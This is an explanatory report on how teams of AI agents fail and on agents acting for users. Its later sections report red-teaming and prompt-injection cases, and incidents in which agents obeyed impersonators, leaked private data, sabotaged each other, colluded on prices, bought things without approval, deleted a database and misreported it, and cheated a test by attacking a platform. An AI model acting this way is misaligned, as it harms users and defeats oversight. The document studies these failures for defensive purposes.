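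Here, someone reviewing each agent's work separately might find nothing to correct, unlike with the €210 fare, where one agent misreported a price and the others missed it. The planner could have mentioned late arrivals in its briefs, but it wrote them before any agent had found a flight.

### How a group loses information

Because each agent has its own history, the hotel agent sees the 23:40 arrival only if another agent sends it, and the sender has to predict which details will matter to the receiver. Small losses add up across details and handovers. If a request contains ten important details and each handover preserves each of them 98% of the time, all ten survive one handover 82% of the time and three handovers 55% of the time.

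Some requirements also apply to the whole task rather than to any one part. The budget covers the flights and the hotel together, so neither searcher can tell whether the trip is affordable. Even a single agent handling the whole task can fail to meet such requirements. Albayaydh and colleagues describe TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips, on which GPT-4 met all the constraints in 0.6% of its plans, although it met single constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of such models with outside checking programs reached about 65%.

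When a detail goes missing, the next agent may invent a replacement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DCFA* that this does more harm than the gap itself. A later agent can look up a detail that is plainly missing, but an invented one looks like any other fact. If the planner's brief does not mention luggage and the searcher writes "hand luggage only" in its report, the booker cannot tell that the user never said so.

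Later agents rarely check earlier agents' claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Each agent had its own documents and tools, and the tasks ranged from preparing legal files to negotiating contracts. The researchers found no run in which an agent returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. Other agents tend to accept false reports like this and stop trying.

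*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example from forecasting. Agents worked in a chain, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Developers have trouble tracing these failures afterwards. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), when a team of models gets a task wrong, the run often finishes without an error message. Researchers have tried using models to find the decisive mistake, the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best earlier methods picked the right step about 15% of the time in records of ten steps, and almost never in records of nearly 100.

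### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of team failures. It draws on records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, which are ready-made programs for building teams of agents. Human experts read a smaller number of records and identified 14 failure modes. They agreed well on how to apply the list, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled most of the records.

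| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32.3% |
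| Checking the result | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

A single agent can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, so many of these are not strictly coordination failures. The two modes that most clearly need a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, together make up under 3% of the total. That figure may understate the damage done by lost information, because a labeller reads what an agent wrote and can easily miss what it left out. If a missing detail makes a later agent drift from the task, the labeller may record only the drift.

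The shares also depend on which frameworks the researchers chose and how the failures were labelled. An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 records, gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. *MAESTRO* found that different models judging the same failed runs disagreed about the causes.

A failure can be common without doing much damage. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 failure modes to newer models that each directed an investigation, a simpler arrangement than a full team. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and they separated failure from success better than any other mode for all three models tested.

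Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks, ChatDev and AG2. ChatDev, which imitates a software company by giving agents roles such as programmer and reviewer, completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%, and a new structure that sent work back for another round until a senior agent approved it raised it to 40.6%. These percentages fit a set of 32 tasks, which would mean the better repair raised the number completed from eight to 13. AG2 gained about five percentage points at most. ChatDev still failed most of its tasks after the repairs, though some of the remaining failures may have come from the models, which were much weaker than today's.

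### When agents discuss an answer

Many of the frameworks in that study divide up practical work. In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and may change its own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks as debates, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They built a second catalogue of failures from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

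Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates and reached agreement badly in 83.4%. One debate can have several failures, so these figures cannot be compared directly with Cemri and colleagues' shares, which add up to 100%. The 94.9% figure is high almost by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes.

A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. The model that labelled the errors for this comparison was not shown how each debate ended.

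| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| A misreading of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made ordinary mistakes about as often as failed groups, but were much more likely to correct them. Trouble often started in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Agents also became more confident as they talked, even when they were wrong.

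Debate still helped on average. Across six sets of questions, the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. The gain was largest for medical questions, where the discussions relied more on evidence. For ethics questions, debate lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%. Overall, a minority that began with the right answer changed the final answer in 5.8% of debates and lost to the majority in 13.5%.

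Pitre and colleagues then compared debates that used the same questions and differed in only one feature. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Using seven agents instead of three made no significant difference, and neither did giving the agents explicit roles. Adding a hierarchy stopped some groups from switching back and forth between answers, but the failure rate stayed about the same. The debates used open models with 3 to 120 billion weights, so stronger models may debate better. But the result fits the earlier point that a verifier's check helps most when it brings in new evidence.

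### Does a team do better than one agent?

Neither catalogue shows whether the same models would have done better working alone. Kim and colleagues tested this directly, using the four ways of joining agents described in the first section. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, once as a single agent and once in each of the four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Every system had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

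The table gives average success rates for one agent, independent teams (whose members do not communicate), and centralized teams (whose orchestrator also checks the work).

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
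| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, for centralized teams on Finance Agent, to 70.0% worse, for independent teams on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Decentralized teams, in which every agent can message every other, gained 9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6% on Workbench.

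The records show that the two extremes differ in how well their tasks divide. In Finance Agent, one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings and a third works out the effect on the business. Each part makes sense without the others, and the orchestrator combines them at the end. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, but every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third did necessary work. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed to track the materials.

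The trip to Lisbon involves both kinds of work. Agents can collect flight and hotel offers separately, but choosing among the offers is more like crafting the wall, because each choice limits the next.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results. It implies that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, a team has fewer failures left to fix but needs just as much coordination. Generative models keep improving, so a single agent may pass that threshold next year on a task that justifies a team this year.

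The threshold is a rough guide at best. Decentralized teams gained on Workbench, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralized teams lost almost a fifth on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that passes their strictest tests shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks a single agent does well. The evidence that extra agents are less useful on such tasks was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many effects at once. The threshold did give the right prediction for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

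The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measures of how the agents coordinate add very little. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but it could not reliably predict success rates on a new kind of benchmark.

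The computing budgets may have been matched for only part of the computation. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the matching was only partial, the teams had more resources than the single agents and still did no better on average.

The number of turns rises quickly with team size. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7, and a hybrid team, which adds direct messages between members, 44.3. Extending the trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. When they mixed stronger and weaker models in centralized teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers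 under a strong one, so a developer who can run the best model only a few times should probably use those runs for the searching.

### What the 17-fold error figure means

The study's most widely quoted finding is that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized ones. This cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often.

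The 17.2 is a trace-level figure. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in each run's records to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. The task-level figure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. By the averages they report, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. They put the general range at about 1.1 to 1.3.

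Teams in which someone checks the work do better on both measures. But the trace-level figure did not by itself predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. The task-level figure is therefore the better guide for choosing between a team and a single agent. By that measure, independent teams fail about a sixth more often than a single agent.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

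Kim and colleagues tested small teams of models from 2025. Anthropic has since tested much larger groups of newer models on shared work. In the most successful of these experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could post on a shared forum and review the others' findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

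With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately, each assigned to one section of code, found 21. These counts overstate the group's advantage, because it used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found about ten flaws and the separate agents about three. The separate agents had also not been told to look outside the core code, where the group found about half of its flaws. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

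Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed nine that the separate agents found. The two methods therefore complement each other. The group's main advantage was its freedom to choose where to search, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The task also suits a group because the agents do not depend on each other, so if one misses a flaw, the others can carry on.

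### Eighty agents building a game

Mistakes do much more damage in software that many people build together, since one person's change can break another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, and a change counted only after someone merged it into the main version.

All the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people, and the screens were hard to understand. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Explicit roles and hierarchy also did not reduce failures in Pitre and colleagues' debates.

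The groups failed in different ways depending on the model. With 80 agents, groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and merged most of their work.

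Conflicting changes therefore became much less of a problem within a few model generations. But agents that stay out of each other's files can still produce parts that don't fit together, like the late flight and the guesthouse. These agents also shared a goal, and agents given conflicting instructions behaved far worse, as the next section describes.

### Facts that never reach the group

Suppose four agents must choose between two hotels. All four have read that hotel A is central, cheap and well reviewed. Hotel B has four advantages, including step-free access and a late reception, but each agent has read about only one of them. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, so it prefers A. If the agents pooled what they had read, they would count three points for A and four for B.

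Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), research covering 65 studies found that groups of people spend much more time on facts everyone already has than on facts only one member has. They are far less likely to choose correctly than groups in which everyone has all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems on which groups of language models repeated many of the same failures.

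Anthropic tested each model on 400 problems of this kind, in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between job candidates, investments or properties and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have scored 50%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Groups chose wrongly because members did not mention what only they had read, or did not insist on it once the others agreed with each other.

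Stronger models therefore do better here too, though even Mythos 5 still loses about 15 points by splitting the facts among four agents.

Agents also often fail to ask for information. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on whether its instructions said who held the missing document. One agent preparing an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", although it could have used a directory to find the agent that had the report. Lead agents also often submitted their work before the others had replied, especially in larger teams. These runs used newer models than Cemri and colleagues' did, so better models alone have not removed the problem.

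### A central check

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to have one agent or program check all the parts before the team uses them. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents left out something they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. On average, the kinds of team in which agents check each other made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

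Even with fewer errors, centralized teams completed about as many tasks as single agents, averaging 46.3% success against 46.6%, so the check roughly offset the harm from dividing the work. More communication can also create new errors. Misread messages and clashing assignments affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have more lines of communication.

The checker needs to examine the parts together. In the Lisbon example, the checker compared each booking with the user's request and passed them all. It would have caught the problem if it had worked through the trip in order, from landing to collecting the key.

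### Structured handovers and shared records

A developer can require agents to hand over work on a fixed form, with fields for the price, the number of travellers it covers, the source and the time of arrival. Ordinary software can then reject forms with empty fields and compare forms to prevent a fare for one person from becoming a fare for two. *Maat* (2026) describes a system of this kind and sets out which of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure modes each check should address. The paper presents this mapping as conceptual and does not claim to have solved those failures.

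Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs provide some evidence from practice. Agents that succeeded at joint filings compared the terms line by line before submitting them. Other agents mentioned the right fact in a message but filed something different. This does not prove that the comparison caused the success, since more careful agents may do both. A form also covers only what its designer thought of. If it has no field for when reception closes, the agents can fill it in perfectly and still book a guesthouse whose reception closes too early for the user.

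Every agent could also read and add to one shared record, so that no sender has to guess what the others need. Cemri and colleagues propose shared memory and standard message formats, but they did not test either. The hidden-profile experiment indirectly supports sharing a record, because a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. But the experimenters chose those facts and kept them short. A full record of a long task would bring back the problems of long contexts, including old mistakes that later steps repeat.

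The record would therefore work best if it were short and showed where each entry came from. For the trip, it could hold the user's own words, the current offers with links to their pages, and a list of unanswered questions. Software could stop the booker from paying while any question was open, which would prevent the early submissions that Shekkizhar and colleagues saw. It could also label each entry as something the user said, an agent read or an agent assumed, so that "hand luggage only" would reach the booker labelled as an assumption.

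### Training agents together

Cemri and colleagues also suggest training agents as a team, with reinforcement learning that rewards good communication, but they did not test this proposal either. It addresses a real gap, because a model trained mostly on tasks it does alone has rarely been rewarded for sharing a fact that only it has read. The improvement between Claude models shows that coordination can get better, but Anthropic does not say what produced it, and it may have come more from general ability than from practice in groups.

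Rewarding a team is also harder than rewarding one agent. If the trip goes well, every agent could receive the same reward, including one whose message nearly ruined it. To reward the right agent, the training software would have to identify which message determined the outcome. The best methods for finding a decisive mistake still usually pick the wrong step.

A developer who needs a dependable system now can often avoid the problem by dividing the task less. For the trip to Lisbon, several agents could collect offers at the same time, but one agent would read all of them and choose the flights and the hotel together, with both the 23:40 arrival and the 22:00 closing time in its context. A separate check before paying would still be worthwhile, because a single agent can overlook a clash even when it has both times.

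## Delegated authority: acting in a person's name among other people's agents

The agents in the last section worked towards a shared goal. An agent that spends a user's money also deals with shops, airlines and other people's agents, whose interests differ from the user's. It acts in the user's name, so the user may have to pay for whatever it buys and answer for whatever it sends. Besides being good at finding and booking flights, the agent therefore has to work out what the user meant, stay within what the user permitted, recognise who may give it orders, and stop before doing anything irreversible.

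### "Buy me new shoes"

Anthropic uses the request "buy me new shoes" to show how much an instruction can leave out. The user cares about size, price and delivery time but mentions none of them. The table applies the four requirements to this request and to the booker in the Lisbon example.

| Requirement | Buying shoes | Paying for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the user meant | Choose the right size, and a kind of shoe the user wears | Avoid a hotel with stairs if one traveller cannot manage them |
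| Stay within what the user permitted | Don't open a credit account to get the shop's discount | Don't spend over €1,200, or use the card for anything else |
| Recognise who may give orders | Ignore text on a shop's page that tells agents to buy the dearest pair | Treat the airline's messages as information about flights, not as permission to upgrade |
| Stop before an irreversible act | Ask before buying from a shop that refuses returns | Ask before paying for non-refundable flights |

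An agent can stay within its permission and still miss what the user meant. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but he probably had no use for a second one. The opposite mistake is to exceed the agent's permission to get what the user wants. If a user set a limit of €1,200 for a trip, a booking agent would make this mistake by paying €1,230 for an ideal one without asking, even if the user was delighted with it.

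A spending limit in the scaffold would block that payment, but it can't check a purchase against wishes the user never wrote down. The agent has to ask about those, or choose a shop with free returns so that a wrong guess costs little.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people other than an agent's owner can give it orders. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, files and other tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

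The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. Two of them carried out most of the file commands sent by a researcher who was not their owner, even when the commands served no purpose for the owner. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost message and said time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

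Agents also disclosed information they had at first withheld. One refused to give a researcher the social security number in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the social security number and bank account and medical details.

A researcher then changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused his requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

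In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the email software on its machine, and the researcher approved. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and Ash had lost access to its own mailbox until the owner reinstalled the software. A false report does extra harm because it gives the owner no reason to look for the problem. If the booker reports that it reserved a room when it didn't, the travellers may find out only when they reach the hotel.

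The agents resisted many other attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored emails although it had access to the files. A third rejected more than 14 attempts to pass off ordinary text as an administrator's command.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not count every attempt. In a revised version, Shapira and colleagues add that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people write to an agent directly. They had also given the agents more access than the default settings allow. A careful owner would avoid some of these failures, but even a well-configured shopping agent has to read text that strangers wrote.

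### Orders hidden in what an agent reads

The model reads a web page in the same context as the user's request, and training only makes it more likely to follow the user. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means writing a page or message that the model treats as an order. Shapira and colleagues consider this a structural feature of today's models, not a bug that developers can simply fix.

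A planted instruction can also last beyond one conversation. In one case, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added new rules. Ash followed them and removed people from the server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. Ash had no way to tell whether its owner approved of the changes.

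Shapira and colleagues trace many of these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable record of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully, which for a shopping agent could easily be a seller.

### Agents that buy and sell

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that a group mostly from Microsoft built to test how well agents buy on a customer's behalf. The experiments included up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers wanted either Mexican food or building work, and their agents could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

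The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = V × F − P

where V is what the right purchase is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If the same rule applied to shoes that cost €60 on average, the right pair would be worth €120. Buying it for €70 would score 50, while buying the wrong size for €45 would score −45. The cheaper purchase is much worse because the user has paid for shoes that don't fit.

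When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Lengthening their list of results from 3 businesses to 100 lowered the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

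The agents also favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely choosing the third. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if the others are no better, but it lets a business win by answering fast instead of charging less. A developer could reduce the problem by having the scaffold block payment until several offers have arrived.

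Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the buyers with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics but was vulnerable to the most aggressive instructions in the restaurant market. The researchers wrote these texts in advance, but a real seller could keep rewriting a page until it worked. The models date from 2025, and the customers and businesses were artificial.

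In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total. Nobody approved the deals beforehand, though Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way in the real world. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some employees' agents secretly used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. Employees did not notice, and on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. User satisfaction is therefore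 weak evidence that an agent is good, because users never see the deal a better agent would have made.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents can also conflict when different people ask for different things. If two people are travelling together and one tells an agent to reserve a hotel for the weekend while the other tells a second agent to rent a flat, each agent might keep cancelling the other's booking.

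Anthropic created a conflict of this kind in the August 2026 study that also had groups of agents build a game. Three agents running on the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's software, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own programs. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the agents reached no settlement. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, the agents reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

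That is a large improvement, but the figure includes any ending that all three agents accepted. Some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to decide which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After it won, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for.

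Those agents had no authority to make that concession. A user who asked for a program in Go may have had a reason that no speed test measures, such as a team that knows only Go. The agents should have stopped the damage, left the program in a working state and asked the users to decide. A developer who counts truces should also count how many the users approved.

### Sellers that collude and sources that lie

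Agents can also cooperate at a user's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. If every seller pays €10 for the product, a seller charging €14 loses its customers to one charging €13, so competition should push the price towards €10. Each agent aimed only to maximise its own profit.

The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages between sellers' agents would therefore not be enough to protect buyers. If every guesthouse in Lisbon charges €220 a night, someone searching for a room cannot tell from the prices alone whether the owners' agents are colluding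 or whether that is the normal price.

In another experiment, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. The scouts followed scripts, and one lied at a set rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

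Making agents more suspicious would solve only part of the problem. An agent that dismissed every lone dissenter would do better with the lying scout but worse in the hidden-profile tests described in the last section, where the group needed to listen to a member whose information contradicted what the others believed. As Anthropic points out, people deal with this partly through institutions. A seller can lose a good reputation, for example, and a court gives less weight to a witness who stands to gain. An agent meeting a seller for the first time usually has nothing similar to rely on. For the trip, it can at least check a claim with someone who has nothing to gain from the sale, such as a past guest who mentions the hotel's stairs.

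### Incidents outside these experiments

In two incidents in 2025, agents overstepped their authority in ordinary use. In February, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought some and had them delivered without asking him to approve the payment. In July, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data.

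In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and had begun looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the software scored the test. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

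METR mainly examined the week of 7 to 13 July. Its staff relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and some of the activity was missing from the data. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would break its limits. But it does show that an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, so clearer instructions alone may not be enough.

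### Why acceptable agents can make an unacceptable group

Spending limits can fail to fit together, like the late flight and the guesthouse in the last section. A user with a budget of €1,200 might allow one agent €700 for flights and another €700 for a hotel. If the agents spend €620 and €690, each stays within its limit, but the total of €1,310 exceeds the budget.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety is often lost when agents form a group. One cause is that a harmful task can be split into parts that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work among several agents. Each part looked innocent enough to get past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

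Agents can also influence one another. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents cited the fact that others were already attacking as a reason to continue. But Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the pricing game is better evidence that good agents can make a bad group. It is acceptable for a single seller to try to make a profit, but several sellers doing so in the same game ended up fixing prices.

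Training agents to cooperate more, or less, could make one of these problems worse. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents in the July incident. Training in the opposite direction has also caused problems. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated contest between businesses. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. A user wants an agent that will work with an airline's agent to fix a wrong date but won't let the airline's agent decide how much to spend. Whether training has achieved this can't be checked by testing only one agent.

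### Remedies and the evidence for them

Developers and researchers have proposed six main remedies. Most have had little direct testing with agents that spend money.

| Remedy | What it could prevent on the trip | What it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Any payment above €1,200 | An unsuitable hotel within the budget | Failures of agents with wide access, but no comparison with narrow access |
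| Confirmation before payment | A booking the user does not want | A mistake that the request for approval leaves out | One known purchase by Operator without it |
| Reversible actions | A permanent loss from a wrong booking | A mistake the user notices too late | Individual cases, such as Replit |
| Agent identity | Orders from someone posing as the user | Lies from a seller whose identity is genuine | A few attempts at impersonation by Shapira and colleagues |
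| Signed payment mandates | A change to the price after approval | A bad choice made before signing | Attacks on test systems |
| Clear liability | A dispute over who repays the €420 | The mistake itself | Proposals only |

How much a developer can do alone depends on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. An organisation that runs every agent can change or stop any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules, but none controls the others' agents. On the open internet, no single authority covers everyone. The planner, searcher, checker and booker are in the first situation with one another, but the booker may be in the second or third when it deals with an airline's agent. In all three situations, the user's side can limit permissions, require confirmation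 and prefer reversible bookings, but identity, mandates and liability work only if other organisations take part.

Narrow permissions work best when ordinary software enforces them. The booker could use a card that accepts only two payments, one to an airline and one to a hotel, with a combined limit of €1,200. That limit would also have stopped the two agents with €700 each from overspending. Permission to read can be as risky as permission to pay. An agent that needs one confirmation email should not have access to the whole mailbox, since it may forward other messages to anyone who asks.

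Confirmation can also fail when the model decides when to ask. OpenAI designed Operator to ask before a purchase, but it did not do so in Fowler's case. A developer can instead have the scaffold hold every payment until the user approves it. The approval screen should show the price and dates from the airline's own page, because a user who sees only the searcher's mistaken €210 will probably approve it. Bansal and colleagues recommend human involvement in high-stakes purchases but did not test it.

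Being able to undo an agent's action helps even when nobody can predict the mistake. Lemkin recovered his data because the database could still be restored, regardless of what the agent had told him. But the option to undo something often costs money. Suppose refundable flights cost €480, all of which the airline would return, and non-refundable ones cost €420. The refundable flights are the better choice if the chance of a wrong booking is above one in eight. At exactly one in eight, the average loss avoided (€420 × 1/8) and the average extra cost (€60 × 7/8) are both €52.50. If the agent makes mistakes less often than that, the non-refundable flights are better. This assumes that the user notices the mistake before the refund deadline.

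Ash refused the false owner when it checked the permanent account ID, but obeyed when it relied on the display name. Its developer could put the owner's ID in its standing instructions, but Shapira and colleagues warn that this works only on a platform with such IDs. An agent that receives email, chat and messages from other companies' agents needs proof of identity that works across all of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* proposes standard agent IDs for this purpose. But even perfect identification would not determine who may give the agent orders, since Ash also obeyed people who had never claimed to be its owner.

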